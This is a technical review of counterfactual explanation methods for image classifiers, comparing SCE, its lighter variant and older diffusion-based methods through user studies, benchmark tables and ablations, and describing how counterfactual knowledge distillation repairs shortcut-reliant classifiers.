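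They recruited 240 people without expertise in the subject and kept 192 after excluding those who misunderstood the task. Each participant saw one type of explanation and judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. One group saw rows of counterfactuals, in which an animal gradually changes from one class to the other. Another saw a plain grid of 50 images, sorted by the classifier's score. A third saw images with regions highlighted to show automatically discovered concepts.

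The counterfactual group answered 84.5% of the questions correctly and the grid group 80.8%, not a significant difference (p = 0.44). The concept group answered 32% correctly, worse than guessing. The table compares the first two groups on four attributes. For each attribute, it also gives the share of predictions that flip when only that attribute changes, and the average change along a row of counterfactuals, on a scale from 0 to 1.

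| Attribute | Predictions flipped | Change in counterfactuals | Correct with counterfactuals | Correct with grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | 41.7% | 0.662 | 100.0% | 85.9% |
| Colour of the animal | 7.1% | 0.440 | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Shape of the blocks | 3.9% | 0.624 | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.045 | 79.0% | 95.8% |

Counterfactuals helped people find the legs and the colour, but misled some of them about the background. Of the 21 people who mentioned noticing its slight change, 12 concluded that the classifier used it. A change of 0.045, which would hardly affect a closeness measure, was enough to cause errors. These 12 people were not entirely wrong, because changing the background flipped predictions almost as often as changing the blocks did, but unlike the blocks, the background pushed the score in no consistent direction.

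These counterfactuals would score poorly on sparsity. The four average changes in the table give a sparsity of about 0.44, even though the three large changes all involve features that the classifier uses. The size of a change also does not indicate how important the feature is, since the shape of the blocks changed more than the colour but had less influence.

Some errors came from participants' assumptions rather than from the images. Many participants expected a relevant attribute to match the class in every picture, and most of them failed to find the colour bias. Instructions that explain correlations might help such people more than a better counterfactual would.

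More recent studies often measure something other than understanding. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) uses data in which 206 people rated 30 counterfactuals for tabular data on qualities such as trust, feasibility and completeness. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* tests realism by asking seven ophthalmologists and four AI researchers to pick the generated retinal image out of three. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) does not test whether clinicians find its images useful, and leaves that to future work.

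*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compares automated metrics with people's ratings of the same explanations. Adding more metrics to a model that predicts the ratings did not improve its predictions and often made them worse. A counterfactual can therefore score well on many metrics without people rating it highly.

High ratings don't prove understanding either. Bender and colleagues warn that people may prefer the explanation they expected, and they use gain, the improvement after retraining, as a substitute for a user study. But gain depends on a simulated user who knows the correct answers, so it can't show whether a real person would notice the change.

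Neither Singla and colleagues nor Sixt and colleagues computed sparsity, diversity or the dominant rate, so it is still unknown whether high values of these measures lead to better understanding. Researchers could test this with Sixt and colleagues' task by showing people counterfactuals from several methods, computing the measures on the same images, and checking which measures predict the number of correct answers.

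## What the published comparisons of SCE show

Bender and colleagues compared SCE with ACE, DiME and FastDiME on six combinations of dataset and classifier. SCE did best on most of them, with the largest margin on the toy squares and a very small one on tissue images. On ordinary photographs of smiles, it did worse than all three older methods when failed attempts were counted.

The figures for this comparison come from the only version of the preprint that Bender and colleagues have posted, from June 2025. Anyone citing these figures should first check them against the journal version, in volume 174 of *Pattern Recognition*.

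### The six settings

All four methods used the same implementation of a diffusion model, so a better generator is unlikely to explain the differences in their results. Five of the six classifiers are versions of ResNet-18, a fairly small image network that Bender and colleagues fine-tuned for each task. The other is a vision transformer (ViT), a network that splits the image into patches and relates them to one another.

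Two settings use ordinary CelebA faces, one with "smiling" as the class and the other with "blond". Hair covers many more pixels than a mouth, so the blond task needs a larger change to the image. The 40 attribute scores are the ground truth.

In two other settings, one for ResNet-18 and one for the ViT, the researchers added a copyright tag to the bottom right corner of the CelebA photographs. Its presence correlates with smiling. The tag is easy to learn because its appearance and position are nearly the same in every image. Because the researchers added the tag, they have a mask that separates it from the face and can measure directly where a counterfactual changed the picture.

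On Square, the ground truth is the true brightness and position values. On Camelyon17, it is the pair of scores from the model trained on unbiased data. Malignancy and hospital coincide completely in the Camelyon17 training data, so a classifier has no basis for learning one rather than the other.

### Counting the failed attempts

Each cell below gives the flip rate, the non-adversarial rate (NA) and their product, all in percent. The product is the share of attempted images that flipped the predictions of both the explained classifier and its distilled copy.

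| Setting | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smile | 99.0 / 98.0 / 97 | 100.0 / 91.0 / 91 | 100.0 / 78.0 / 78 | 81.0 / 92.6 / 75 |
| CelebA, blond | 51.0 / 80.4 / 41 | 92.0 / 64.1 / 59 | 75.0 / 52.3 / 39 | 91.0 / 97.8 / 89 |
| Smile with tag, ResNet-18 | 34.0 / 55.9 / 19 | 88.5 / 12.4 / 11 | 57.5 / 14.8 / 9 | 94.0 / 100.0 / 94 |
| Smile with tag, ViT | 59.0 / 54.6 / 32 | 90.0 / 15.6 / 14 | 75.0 / 10.7 / 8 | 66.5 / 63.9 / 42 |
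| Square | 3.4 / 100.0 / 3 | 31.9 / 28.4 / 9 | 24.0 / 36.7 / 9 | 100.0 / 96.1 / 96 |
| Camelyon17 | 56.5 / 29.2 / 16 | 93.0 / 44.6 / 41 | 77.5 / 60.0 / 47 | 53.0 / 100.0 / 53 |

Bender and colleagues write that SCE ranks first on NA in five of the six settings, but their table shows it first in only four. ACE ranks above it on smiles and on Square, although the Square result covers only the 3.4% of images that ACE flipped. When the methods are ranked by the product, SCE is first in five settings and last on smiles.

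The percentages are consistent with 100 attempted images for each ordinary CelebA task and 200 for the copyright-tag and Camelyon17 settings. For example, SCE's NA of 92.6% on smiles is 75 out of 81. With 200 images per method, chance can produce a difference of about ten percentage points, so SCE's lead over FastDiME on Camelyon17 may be due to chance. SCE's deficit against ACE on smiles is too large to explain that way.

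When a ViT replaces ResNet-18, SCE's rank is stable, but the share of images that flipped both models falls from 94% to 42%. Bender and colleagues describe SCE's performance as fairly stable, but it will probably fail more often on transformers than the ResNet results suggest.

ACE may have done so badly on Square because it has difficulty with large changes, such as darkening an entire background. It flipped 99% of the smile photographs, in line with what Jeanneret and colleagues found for their own method, so the implementation evidently works on the kind of task ACE was built for. The preprint does not list ACE's settings for Square, and more noise might have helped.

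NA may be biased towards SCE in these figures too. In a later evaluation, Zeid and Bender describe the scoring model as a smoothed classifier trained similarly to the surrogate, which would make the bias strongest. Their NA scores for smiles almost match the original ones (98.0% for ACE in both papers), so the original comparison may have used such a model too.

### Sparsity, diversity and the dominant feature

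These are the scores for sparsity and diversity, in percent:

| Setting | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smile | 78.9 / 19.2 | 73.0 / 42.4 | 70.7 / 38.8 | 76.3 / 72.9 |
| CelebA, blond | 75.8 / 46.6 | 72.3 / 51.9 | 72.2 / 39.2 | 79.3 / 75.5 |
| Smile with tag, ResNet-18 | 29.3 / 1.8 | 4.3 / 0.0 | 7.9 / 0.1 | 72.5 / 30.9 |
| Smile with tag, ViT | 64.8 / 0.5 | 5.2 / 0.0 | 7.9 / 0.1 | 95.1 / 22.7 |
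| Square | 99.5 / 0.0 | 92.0 / 0.4 | 87.9 / 1.6 | 95.4 / 95.5 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.0 / 18.6 | 45.9 / 8.3 | 55.2 / 8.2 | 58.0 / 33.6 |

On the ordinary CelebA tasks, all the sparsity scores lie between 70% and 80%. If the changes in the 40 attributes were independent random numbers from one normal distribution, sparsity would still average about 68%, and more if some attributes varied more than others. The scores are therefore weak evidence that any of the four methods makes sparse changes to faces.

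The same calculation for Camelyon17, with only two features, gives about 56% for random changes. SCE's score is 58.0%, which means that the smaller change was on average 42% as large as the larger one. In many of these images, both the apparent malignancy and the apparent hospital must have changed noticeably, and a pathologist could not tell from the picture which change mattered.

The copyright-tag settings give better evidence. Scores as low as 4.3% are implausible with 40 attributes but could easily arise from two numbers, one for the change inside the tag and one for the change outside it. If Bender and colleagues computed the scores this way, SCE mostly changed one region, while DiME changed both about equally in both of its attempts, which would explain its diversity of zero.

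SCE has the highest diversity in every setting. The older methods have no mechanism for diversity, and their second counterfactual differs from the first only because the search uses another random seed. The comparison therefore shows that the lock increases diversity, but not that it works better than an alternative such as DiVE's penalty on similar counterfactuals, which Bender and colleagues did not test.

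The lock also depends on where the features are. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* that SCE can separate features only if they occupy different parts of the image. The square and its background meet this condition, and SCE's diversity on those images is 95.5%. In tissue images, signs of which hospital the image came from can cover the same pixels as the tumour, which probably explains why diversity is only 33.6%.

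On the dominant rate, SCE clearly leads only on Square, where it scores 103.9% against 36.7% for ACE. FastDiME scores slightly higher than SCE with the tag on ResNet-18 (86.6% against 81.7%) and about the same on Camelyon17 (64.5% against 64.8%), while ACE and SCE both score 100% on the ViT. But SCE never scores below 64%, whereas each of the other methods scores below 13% on at least one dataset. DiME scores zero on Square, so none of its counterfactuals there changed the background, even though this classifier mostly uses the background.

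### Removing one mechanism at a time

Bender and colleagues also ran SCE on Square with each of its four mechanisms switched off in turn. All figures are percentages.

| Version of SCE | Flip rate | NA | Dominant rate | Sparsity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100.0 | 96.1 | 103.9 | 95.4 | 95.5 |
| Without the surrogate | 2.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 37.0 |
| Without the diffusion model | 48.5 | 41.4 | 55.1 | 88.8 | 74.8 |
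| Without the sparsity mechanisms | 100.0 | 93.6 | 25.8 | 61.7 | 6.5 |
| Without the lock | 98.0 | 89.0 | 90.5 | 94.0 | 7.4 |

Without the surrogate, SCE's flip rate falls to only 2.0%, close to ACE's 3.4%. This makes sense because SCE's gradient step differs from ACE's mainly in using the surrogate. Most of SCE's advantage over ACE on this dataset therefore seems to come from the surrogate's smoother gradient. Giving ACE the same surrogate would test this directly.

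Without the diffusion model, the search still changes the classifier's prediction for about half the images, but the copy's prediction changes too in fewer than half of those cases. Only 20% of attempts change both predictions, compared with 96% for the complete method.

The row without sparsity is the least expected. Diversity fell to 6.5%, lower than without the lock, although the lock was still on. One possible explanation is that the first counterfactual now changes both the square and the background, which leaves nothing separate for the next search to find. Another is that switching off RePaint, one of the sparsity mechanisms, also disabled part of the lock, because the lock works through RePaint in pixel space.

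The dominant rate fell from 103.9% to 25.8% in the same row. A penalty on pixel differences should favour the small square over the large background, so removing it should have raised the rate. The repeated restoration, which isolated the background in the worked case, must have had the stronger effect.

These results all come from one toy dataset. Its images vary in only four ways, and its two competing features never overlap, which suits a method that restores and locks regions of the image. Each mechanism's contribution could be quite different on photographs. For example, Zeid and Bender's later version of SCE flipped both models' predictions on 28% of blond-task photographs when it used the original classifier's gradient and on 72% when it used the surrogate's. The surrogate helped a great deal, but the search still sometimes succeeded without it.

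The ablation also lacks a measure of variation across repeated runs, which matters for the smaller differences. When Bender and colleagues repeated the Square test with four random seeds in October 2026, SCE's NA had a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points. The drop from 96.1% to 89.0% without the lock is 7.1 points, not much larger than that standard deviation.

Diversity varied far more, averaging 73.3% with a standard deviation of 42.4 points. This is consistent with three runs near 98% and one near zero. The new method in the same paper, which has no lock, shows the same pattern. Perhaps the classifier in the near-zero run used only one feature, so there was no second counterfactual to find.

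### What the pictures show

For each task, the preprint shows two correctly classified images, one from each class. Each image comes with one counterfactual from each older method and one or two from SCE, as many as its lock allowed. All four methods handle smiles well. On the harder tasks, ACE often flips the decision with an image that is hard to distinguish from the factual, and the results of DiME and FastDiME look similar. SCE makes visible changes, such as giving the square a different background.

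For the blond task, SCE found changes to hair colour and changes to features that distinguish men from women. Bender and colleagues conclude that the classifier is a Clever Hans predictor. This is the most useful of the visual findings, because nobody planted the shortcut. A few pictures can't show how often the shortcut causes mistakes, but the user can see from them what to test next, such as the accuracy on real photographs of blond men.

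The two counterfactuals for a smile are less convincing. One covers the smile with heavy makeup. The other outlines the face in black but leaves the person smiling, so it is a false counterfactual, although Bender and colleagues present both as ways of reducing the smile. The classifier may respond to dark outlines in general, or the picture may contain an adversarial pattern that transfers to the copy. An NA of 92.6% is compatible with both explanations. Drawing a similar outline on other smiling faces and classifying them again would help to distinguish between them.

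Later remarks by SCE's own developers give some reason for scepticism. Zeid and Bender note that SCE "overshoots" on blond hair, changing the face more than is needed to flip the classifier's decision. In the October paper, Bender and colleagues observe that SCE often flips decisions about faces by using masks and textures that lie off the manifold of faces. They also treat measures such as NA and sparsity as necessary but not sufficient, because a meaningless change can score well if it transfers between the models used for scoring. They give more weight to whether the counterfactuals help to repair the classifier.

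### Later tests and newer methods

SCE's developers later retested it on classifiers trained from scratch, with 98% of the training images following the shortcut. On Square, SCE flipped both models in 36.0% of attempts in the January 2026 paper by Bender and Morik and 92.1% in the October paper, compared with 96% in the original. The two later papers describe very similar classifiers and data, so the difference probably comes from the search settings or from the particular classifier that training produced. A user who runs SCE once on a new classifier could get either result.

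This hardly affects the order of the four methods on Square. The best of the older methods reached 6.5% in January and 8.0% in October, far behind SCE both times. On the blond task, Bender and Morik report 92.0% for SCE and at most 26.5% for the others. On Camelyon17, however, SCE has an NA of 78.9% in the October paper, compared with 100% originally.

Both later papers also compare SCE with a new method by the same group, DiDAE (Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders). DiDAE describes the image with a *foundation model*, a large network trained on varied data, and moves this description along a single direction that corresponds to one feature, such as hair colour. A diffusion model then turns the changed description back into an image. DiDAE needs no gradients, so it is much faster than SCE. In the October test on Square, DiDAE made about 48 counterfactuals per second on one graphics processor,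 while SCE took about 50 seconds for each one.

SCE flipped both models' decisions more often than DiDAE did. On Square, the October figures are 92.1% for SCE and 81.9% for DiDAE, even though DiDAE had an advantage there because its encoder had learned the true brightness and position values. On the blond task, Bender and Morik report 92.0% for SCE and 42.0% for DiDAE. SCE is therefore still the more reliable of the two at changing a decision, if the user can wait. According to Bender and Morik, it doesn't work for classifiers that consist of a single layer on top of a fixed foundation model, because its distillation needs a network that it can retrain from random weights.

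A search in October 2026 found no tests of SCE by groups that included none of SCE's authors. Other groups usually compare their methods with older ones. For example, the CelebA comparison in *MaskDiME* covers eight methods, including ACE, DiME and FastDiME, but not SCE.

The search also found no direct comparison between SCE and LeapFactual, the flow-based method by Cao and colleagues. The October paper uses an ordinary diffusion autoencoder as a stand-in for LeapFactual and other gradient-free methods, on the grounds that they all find only one direction of change per classifier. The stand-in failed on every image in Square, but this is weak evidence of how LeapFactual would perform. The stand-in moves every image straight across the decision boundary, whereas LeapFactual follows a learned flow whose path depends on the image.

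## Running SCE without training a generator

SCE needs a diffusion model trained on the dataset, so users have to train a new one for each new kind of image. Passing gradients back through the denoising chain also takes a lot of memory. Zeid and Bender measured a peak of 53 gigabytes of GPU memory on CelebA photographs of only 128 by 128 pixels.

SCE-LITE-HQ, from March 2026, keeps the surrogate but uses a large pretrained generator. The generator is Stable Diffusion 3 for photographs and PathLDM, a diffusion model of microscope slides, for tissue images. The method searches the generator's latent space without changing the generator itself, and can produce images of up to 1024 by 1024 pixels.

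### One iteration

An encoder turns the factual into a latent code $z_0$, and a decoder $D$ turns codes back into images. Stable Diffusion 3 is a *rectified flow*, a form of flow matching with straight paths between images and noise. Zeid and Bender put the clean image at $t=0$ and the noise at $t=1$, the reverse of the order used for flows earlier:

$$z_t=(1-t)\,z_0+t\,\epsilon$$

The network predicts the velocity $v=\epsilon-z_0$. Substituting this into the formula gives an estimate of the clean code in one step:

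$$\hat z=z_t-t\,v$$

For PathLDM, the method uses FastDiME's one-step estimate on latent codes instead. An iteration then runs as follows:

1. Predict $v$ and move $z_t$ a short way along the flow towards $t=0$.
2. Compute $\hat z$, decode it, and take the gradient of the surrogate's loss $\ell$ for the target class $y'$.
3. Add the gradient of the closeness penalties and take a step of size $\eta$:

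$$g=\beta\,\nabla_{\hat z}\,\ell\bigl(\hat f(D(\hat z)),y'\bigr)+\nabla_{z_t}\bigl(\lambda_1\|z_t-z_0\|_1+\lambda_2\|z_t-z_0\|_2\bigr),\qquad z_t\leftarrow z_t-\eta\,g$$

4. Reset the regions where the decoded estimate barely differs from the factual.

The method backpropagates the surrogate's gradient only through the decoder, to $\hat z$, and then applies that gradient to $z_t$. This shortcut saves most of the time and memory.

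A single latent value with $z_0=1$ and noise of −0.6 has $z_t=0.2$ and $v=-1.6$ at $t=0.5$. A flow step to $t=0.4$ raises $z_t$ to 0.36, and the clean estimate is $0.36+0.4\times1.6=1$, which matches $z_0$. Suppose the surrogate contributes a gradient of 2, with $\lambda_1=0.5$, $\lambda_2=0$ and $\eta=0.1$. The penalty contributes −0.5 because $z_t$ is below $z_0$, so $g=1.5$ and $z_t$ falls to 0.21. With the same velocity, the clean estimate falls to 0.85.

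The example also exposes some details to watch when implementing the method:

- The printed pseudocode computes the estimate after the flow step but with the old $t$. That would give 1.16 instead of 1.
- The penalty compares a noisy code with a clean one. Without the surrogate, it would raise $z_t$ from 0.36 to 0.41 and the estimate from 1 to 1.05, away from the factual. Penalizing the difference between $\hat z$ and $z_0$ would avoid this.
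- The reset inserts the clean value 1, although the generator expects a noisy value at $t=0.4$. FastDiME inserts an equally noisy copy of the factual, which would be 0.36 here. According to *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, it also waits for some steps before applying its mask, so that small changes can accumulate.

Unlike SCE, the published loop never checks the original classifier's decision. It runs for a fixed number of steps and returns the decoded image, so the user has to test whether the decision has flipped. Resetting a region's code doesn't restore its pixels exactly, because the encoder and decoder lose some detail. Zeng and colleagues call this loss a main reason why latent methods alter parts of the image that should stay fixed. It is easy to copy the factual's pixels back outside the edited region, as CLEAR does, but the classifier then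 has to evaluate the image again.

### The exclusion mask

For further counterfactuals, the method uses the pixel lock described earlier. Let $C$ be the map of summed differences between the factual and the earlier counterfactuals, and $\tau$ the threshold on these differences. The exclusion mask $m$ is 1 where $C<\tau$ and 0 elsewhere. Zeid and Bender write that this blocks the features already found, but their own reset rule makes it do the opposite:

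$$z_t\leftarrow(1-m)\odot z_t+m\odot z_0$$

A mask value of 1 restores the factual. Suppose the first counterfactual darkened the hair, so that $C$ is 0.4 on the hair and 0.01 on the mouth, and $\tau$ is 0.1. The mask is then 0 on the hair and 1 on the mouth, so the second search can change only the hair, which is the region it should avoid.

Changing the condition to $C\ge\tau$ fixes this. The error may come from mixing two conventions. In FastDiME's mask, a 1 marks the pixels that may change, and the printed inequality would be correct under that convention.

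The code behind the published results probably does block used regions, since SCE-LITE-HQ's diversity on the blond task is 62.4%, against 39.9% for FastDiME, which has no such mechanism. Anyone working from the printed equations should still make two counterfactuals of one image and check that the second leaves the first one's region unchanged.

The exclusion mask also seems to replace the mask for barely changed regions in these later searches, which would let small stray changes remain. Restoring a region if either mask is 1 would preserve the effects of both masks.

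### Which gradient to follow

Zeid and Bender ran the search on the blond task with seven different gradients. The "both flipped" column shows how often an attempt changed the decisions of both the original classifier and the copy used for scoring. All figures are percentages and are consistent with 100 photographs per row.

| Gradient | NA | Both flipped | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier, raw | 44.4 | 28.0 | 75.5 |
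| SmoothGrad | 80.0 | 56.0 | 61.3 |
| SmoothDiff | 52.2 | 35.0 | 75.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 55.4 | 36.0 | 74.6 |
| SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients | 29.5 | 18.0 | 67.3 |
| SmoothDiff with Integrated Gradients | 34.3 | 23.0 | 70.1 |
| Surrogate | 86.7 | 72.0 | 62.4 |

With raw gradients, more than half of the flips did not transfer to the copy, even though Stable Diffusion 3 was the generator. This fits Zaher and colleagues' warning that searching a latent space can still produce adversarial examples.

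SmoothGrad averages the original classifier's gradient over many noisy copies of the image. It raises NA from 44.4% to 80.0% without using a distilled model, so most of the improvement seems to come from smoothing. This weakens the suspicion that NA favours methods that search on a distilled model, but doesn't remove it entirely, because the smoothed scoring copy may favour any smoothed search.

The surrogate's lead over SmoothGrad in NA (72 of 83 flips against 56 of 70) could be due to chance. Its lead in the number of images that flipped both models (72 against 56) is less likely to be due to chance. SmoothGrad may still be the better choice for a handful of images because it needs no surrogate, although it needs many gradients per step.

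Integrated Gradients is a heatmap method that averages the gradient along a path from a blank reference image to the input, then multiplies the average by each value's distance from that reference. The result is each value's share of the score rather than a slope, which is probably why the method works less well for choosing a direction.

Diversity is 13 points lower with the surrogate than with raw gradients. The raw-gradient score may be partly spurious, because two unrelated adversarial patterns also count as diverse. But SCE reached a diversity of 74.6% on the same task with an NA of 100%, so robust counterfactuals can be more varied than those of SCE-LITE-HQ.

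### How it compares with SCE

Zeid and Bender tested both methods on four tasks. For one task, they selected the training photographs so that most people with blond hair were women and most people with dark hair were men. Each cell gives two percentages, NA (the share of attempts that flipped both models) and diversity.

| Task | SCE | SCE-LITE-HQ |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 100.0 / 90.0 / 74.6 | 86.7 / 72.0 / 62.4 |
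| Smile | 92.1 / 70.0 / 74.2 | 100.0 / 71.0 / 50.8 |
| Blond with gender shortcut | 98.9 / 86.5 / 45.6 | 100.0 / 82.8 / 35.8 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.3 / 50.5 / 32.2 | 75.8 / 47.5 / 38.9 |

The SCE-LITE-HQ paper claims that its method achieves the highest fidelity on datasets with a shortcut, but this fails on one of the two such datasets in the table and holds on the other only by a negligible margin. On Camelyon17, SCE-LITE-HQ's NA is almost 20 points below SCE's. On the gender shortcut, it leads by about one point, and SCE's 98.9% would correspond to two failures among 175 flips.

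Discarding every image that the copy rejects nearly removes the gap between SCE and SCE-LITE-HQ on Camelyon17, leaving each with usable images for roughly half of its attempts. SCE-LITE-HQ flips the original classifier more often than SCE (about 63% of attempts against 53%, judging from the printed rates), but about a quarter of its flips fail on the copy.

SCE-LITE-HQ is much faster than SCE. On the photographs with the gender shortcut, it took 0.66 seconds per image on one graphics processor, while SCE took 32.4 seconds. These times don't include training the surrogate. SCE-LITE-HQ's peak memory was 11.6 gigabytes.

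Zeid and Bender attribute SCE's lead on the ordinary tasks to its task-specific generator. That is plausible, but SCE-LITE-HQ also searches in a different space, uses a gradient that takes less compute and omits the check on the original classifier. Running SCE-LITE-HQ's search with a generator trained on CelebA would show how much the generator matters.

All of these CelebA scores are for images of 128 by 128 pixels, far below the 1024 recommended for Stable Diffusion 3. The only results at the higher resolution are example pictures. In one, the search changes the eye colour as well as the hair, and Zeid and Bender conclude that the classifier associates blue eyes with blond hair. FastDiME, at a lower resolution, did not show this.

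The conclusion needs another test, because Stable Diffusion 3 has probably learned the same association and could have changed the eyes by itself. One test is to recolour only the eyes in the factual and classify it again. The classifier's input size is also worth checking, because if the classifier shrinks every photograph first, some fine detail in a large counterfactual cannot have affected the decision.

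### Baseline scores that changed between papers

Zeid and Bender reimplemented and retuned the older methods. The NA scores for smiles almost match the originals, but on Camelyon17, FastDiME's NA is 36.0% instead of the 60.0% that Bender and colleagues published. Those percentages correspond to roughly 54 of 150 flips and 93 of 155, a difference too large to be due to chance.

A stricter scoring copy is unlikely to be the whole reason, because the scores of ACE and DiME rose by about three points. FastDiME's new settings may have contributed. Sparsity on Camelyon17 changed even more. Among the four methods in both comparisons, SCE fell from the highest score (58.0%) to the lowest (37.6%), and DiME rose from the lowest (45.9%) to the highest (65.8%).

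The new table also has internal problems. For ACE on the gender shortcut, it lists an NA of 38.8% and a success rate on the copy of 67.5%. Dividing the second number by the first gives a sensible flip rate on the other tasks, but here it gives 174%. The two numbers may have been swapped, in which case the flip rate would be 57%. For Camelyon17, the gains of the three older methods are identical to the original ones even though the other scores are new, so the gains were probably copied.

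SCE has the highest NA on Camelyon17 in both papers, but the order of the other methods depends on the implementation. A new method's score is therefore comparable only with baselines run on the same classifier, images and scoring copy. Comparing SCE-LITE-HQ's 75.8% with the original 60.0% for FastDiME would understate SCE-LITE-HQ's lead by 24 points.

### When to train a generator

Memory use alone is not a good reason to give up a generator trained on the dataset. FastDiME uses such a generator and needed less than a gigabyte in the same runtime test, because it relies on a one-step estimate instead of passing gradients through the denoising chain. The same estimate should greatly reduce SCE's memory use with its own diffusion model, though nobody has published a test of that combination.

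The pretrained generator's ability to reproduce the images matters more. PathLDM can reproduce tissue images, but many medical specialities have no equivalent model. Farid and colleagues also warn that large general models can carry social biases into the explanations.

The unguided pass recommended earlier for a single image is also a test of the pretrained generator. One can run it on a few hundred images, first without noise and then with as much noise as the search will use. If the classifier's decision changes for more than a few percent of the images, it is better to train a generator, or at least to fine-tune the pretrained one on the dataset.

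Training a generator is also worthwhile if there are many images to explain and the counterfactuals have to be as robust as possible, since SCE's NA was clearly higher on two of the four tasks. It makes little sense for a small dataset or a single investigation, because a pretrained generator that passes the trial will produce results the same day.

A pretrained generator also helps when the shortcut almost perfectly predicts the label in the dataset. For example, a generator trained only on the biased Camelyon17 images gets no examples of malignant tissue from the "benign" hospital, so it may be unable to produce such images. Zeid and Bender suggest that PathLDM's counterfactuals were more useful for repairing the classifier because PathLDM was trained on a broader collection.

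## Using counterfactuals to find and repair a shortcut

The most practical way to test an explanation is to use it to improve the classifier. If a counterfactual shows that beards affect a hair-colour classifier, retraining the classifier with more pictures of bearded blond men should make it more accurate. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced *Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (CFKD), which does this systematically.

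CFKD grew out of work with the chemical company BASF on toxicity tests, in which trained staff count the primordial and growing follicles in slices of rat ovary. A network could already do this with high accuracy. Heatmaps gave no sign that it used the layers of granulosa cells, which define the two classes, but they didn't show what it used instead. The researchers then trained a classifier on cut-out follicles and made counterfactuals for it, which changed the size of the follicle. After three rounds of CFKD, with a person judging 100 counterfactuals per round, the counterfactuals for growing follicles removed granulosa cells instead.

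### One round of CFKD

The method needs a trained classifier, its dataset, a counterfactual explainer such as SCE, and a *teacher* who can recognize the real classes. Each round runs as follows:

1. Generate counterfactuals for the images in the dataset.
2. Let the teacher compare each one with its factual and decide whether it is true or false, that is, whether the feature that defines the class has changed.
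3. Add the false counterfactuals to the training images, with the label of the factual.
4. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged dataset.
5. Generate counterfactuals for the validation images and record how many the teacher accepts as true.

For example, an image of an enlarged primordial follicle enters the training data with the label "primordial". A classifier that relies on size misclassifies this image, so retraining pushes it towards using some other feature.

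The teacher can be a human expert, who sees the two images side by side and clicks one of two buttons. For experiments with thousands of images, researchers usually replace the expert with an *oracle*, a second model trained on data without the shortcut. A third option is to compare the change with a mask $M$ that is 1 where the defining feature is and −1 elsewhere:

$$\sum_i M_i\,|x_i-x'_i|$$

A positive sum means most of the change is in the right place. If the pixel changes add up to 30 in the mouth and 50 elsewhere, the sum is 30 − 50 = −20, and the counterfactual counts as false. This check can go wrong if a faint change to a large background outweighs a clear change to a small mouth. It also can't separate features that share the same pixels, such as the size of a follicle and its cells.

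Suppose a dataset for the hair-colour task has 490 blond women, 10 blond men, 10 non-blond women and 490 non-blond men. A classifier can get 98% of these images right by going by gender alone. We generate one counterfactual for each image in the two large groups, and half of them change the person's gender instead of the hair colour. The teacher rejects these as false, so they keep their original labels:

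| Group | Images before | False counterfactuals added | Images after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 490 | 0 | 490 |
| Blond men | 10 | 245 | 255 |
| Non-blond women | 10 | 245 | 255 |
| Non-blond men | 490 | 0 | 490 |

Gender alone now predicts the correct label for only 980 of 1,490 images (66%), while hair colour still predicts it for all of them. The teacher only had to recognize blond hair, and nobody had to know beforehand that gender was the shortcut.

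### Whether to add the true counterfactuals

The steps above follow the algorithm in Bender and colleagues' October 2025 study of CFKD and add only false counterfactuals. The study's text also describes adding true counterfactuals, labeled with the target class, and the algorithm in the 2023 paper includes this step.

Delzer and Bender discard true counterfactuals because they typically fall in the large groups and would increase the imbalance. In the invented example, however, a blond woman whose hair alone turns dark becomes a non-blond woman, who belongs to a small group. Adding all the true counterfactuals would raise both small groups to 500 and balance the data almost perfectly. The argument for discarding them holds if the search changes hair and gender together, which turns a blond woman into a non-blond man. That could easily happen with a generator trained on few other combinations,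 so a sample of the true counterfactuals is worth checking before deciding whether to discard them.

Training on a counterfactual right at the decision boundary changes the classifier little, so the 2023 paper continued the search until the classifier was 80% confident in the wrong class. With the usual training loss, the size of the gradient on the classifier's score equals the probability it gives to the wrong class, so the gradient is about 1.6 times as large for an image at 80% as for one at 50.5%. Searching much further risks producing an image that has little to do with the factual.

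### Feedback accuracy

Validation accuracy is an unreliable measure of whether a round of CFKD has helped, because the validation images normally come from the same source as the training images and contain the same shortcut. Delzer and Bender trained a classifier on the toy squares that got 97.5% of the validation images right but only 51.1% of a balanced test set. On Camelyon17, the tissue images from two hospitals, the figures were 99.0% and 55.3%. A repair could even lower validation accuracy, because it removes a cue that works on those images.

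Measuring accuracy on each group separately would be better, but this requires knowing the groups, and the small ones may contain too few images. In Delzer and Bender's validation sets, the small groups had two images each, so the accuracy on each could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

CFKD uses *feedback accuracy* instead, the share of counterfactuals of validation images that the teacher accepts as true:

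$$\text{Acc}_{\text{feedback}}=\frac{N_{\text{true}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

If the teacher accepts 60 of 200 counterfactuals before the repair and 150 afterwards, feedback accuracy has risen from 30% to 75%. The 2023 paper tested feedback accuracy on CelebA photographs whose overall brightness always matched the label. As CFKD proceeded, feedback accuracy and accuracy on unbiased test images rose together, while validation accuracy fell. On images of colorectal tissue, where stain strength was the shortcut, feedback accuracy peaked at the same time as test accuracy, but validation accuracy did not.

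But feedback accuracy can only reflect features that the explainer changes. With an explainer like DiME, which never changed the background of the toy squares, a teacher might approve of a classifier that still relied on its shortcut.

### Gain

To compare explainers, the SCE paper by Bender and colleagues runs CFKD with each of them and measures accuracy on test data without the shortcut. *Gain* is the share of the errors that the repair removes:

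$$\text{Gain}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{after}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{before}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{before}}}$$

If accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, the error falls from 40% to 20% and the gain is 50%. A rise from 98% to 99% also halves the error, so the gain is again 50%. If the repair makes the classifier worse, the gain is negative.

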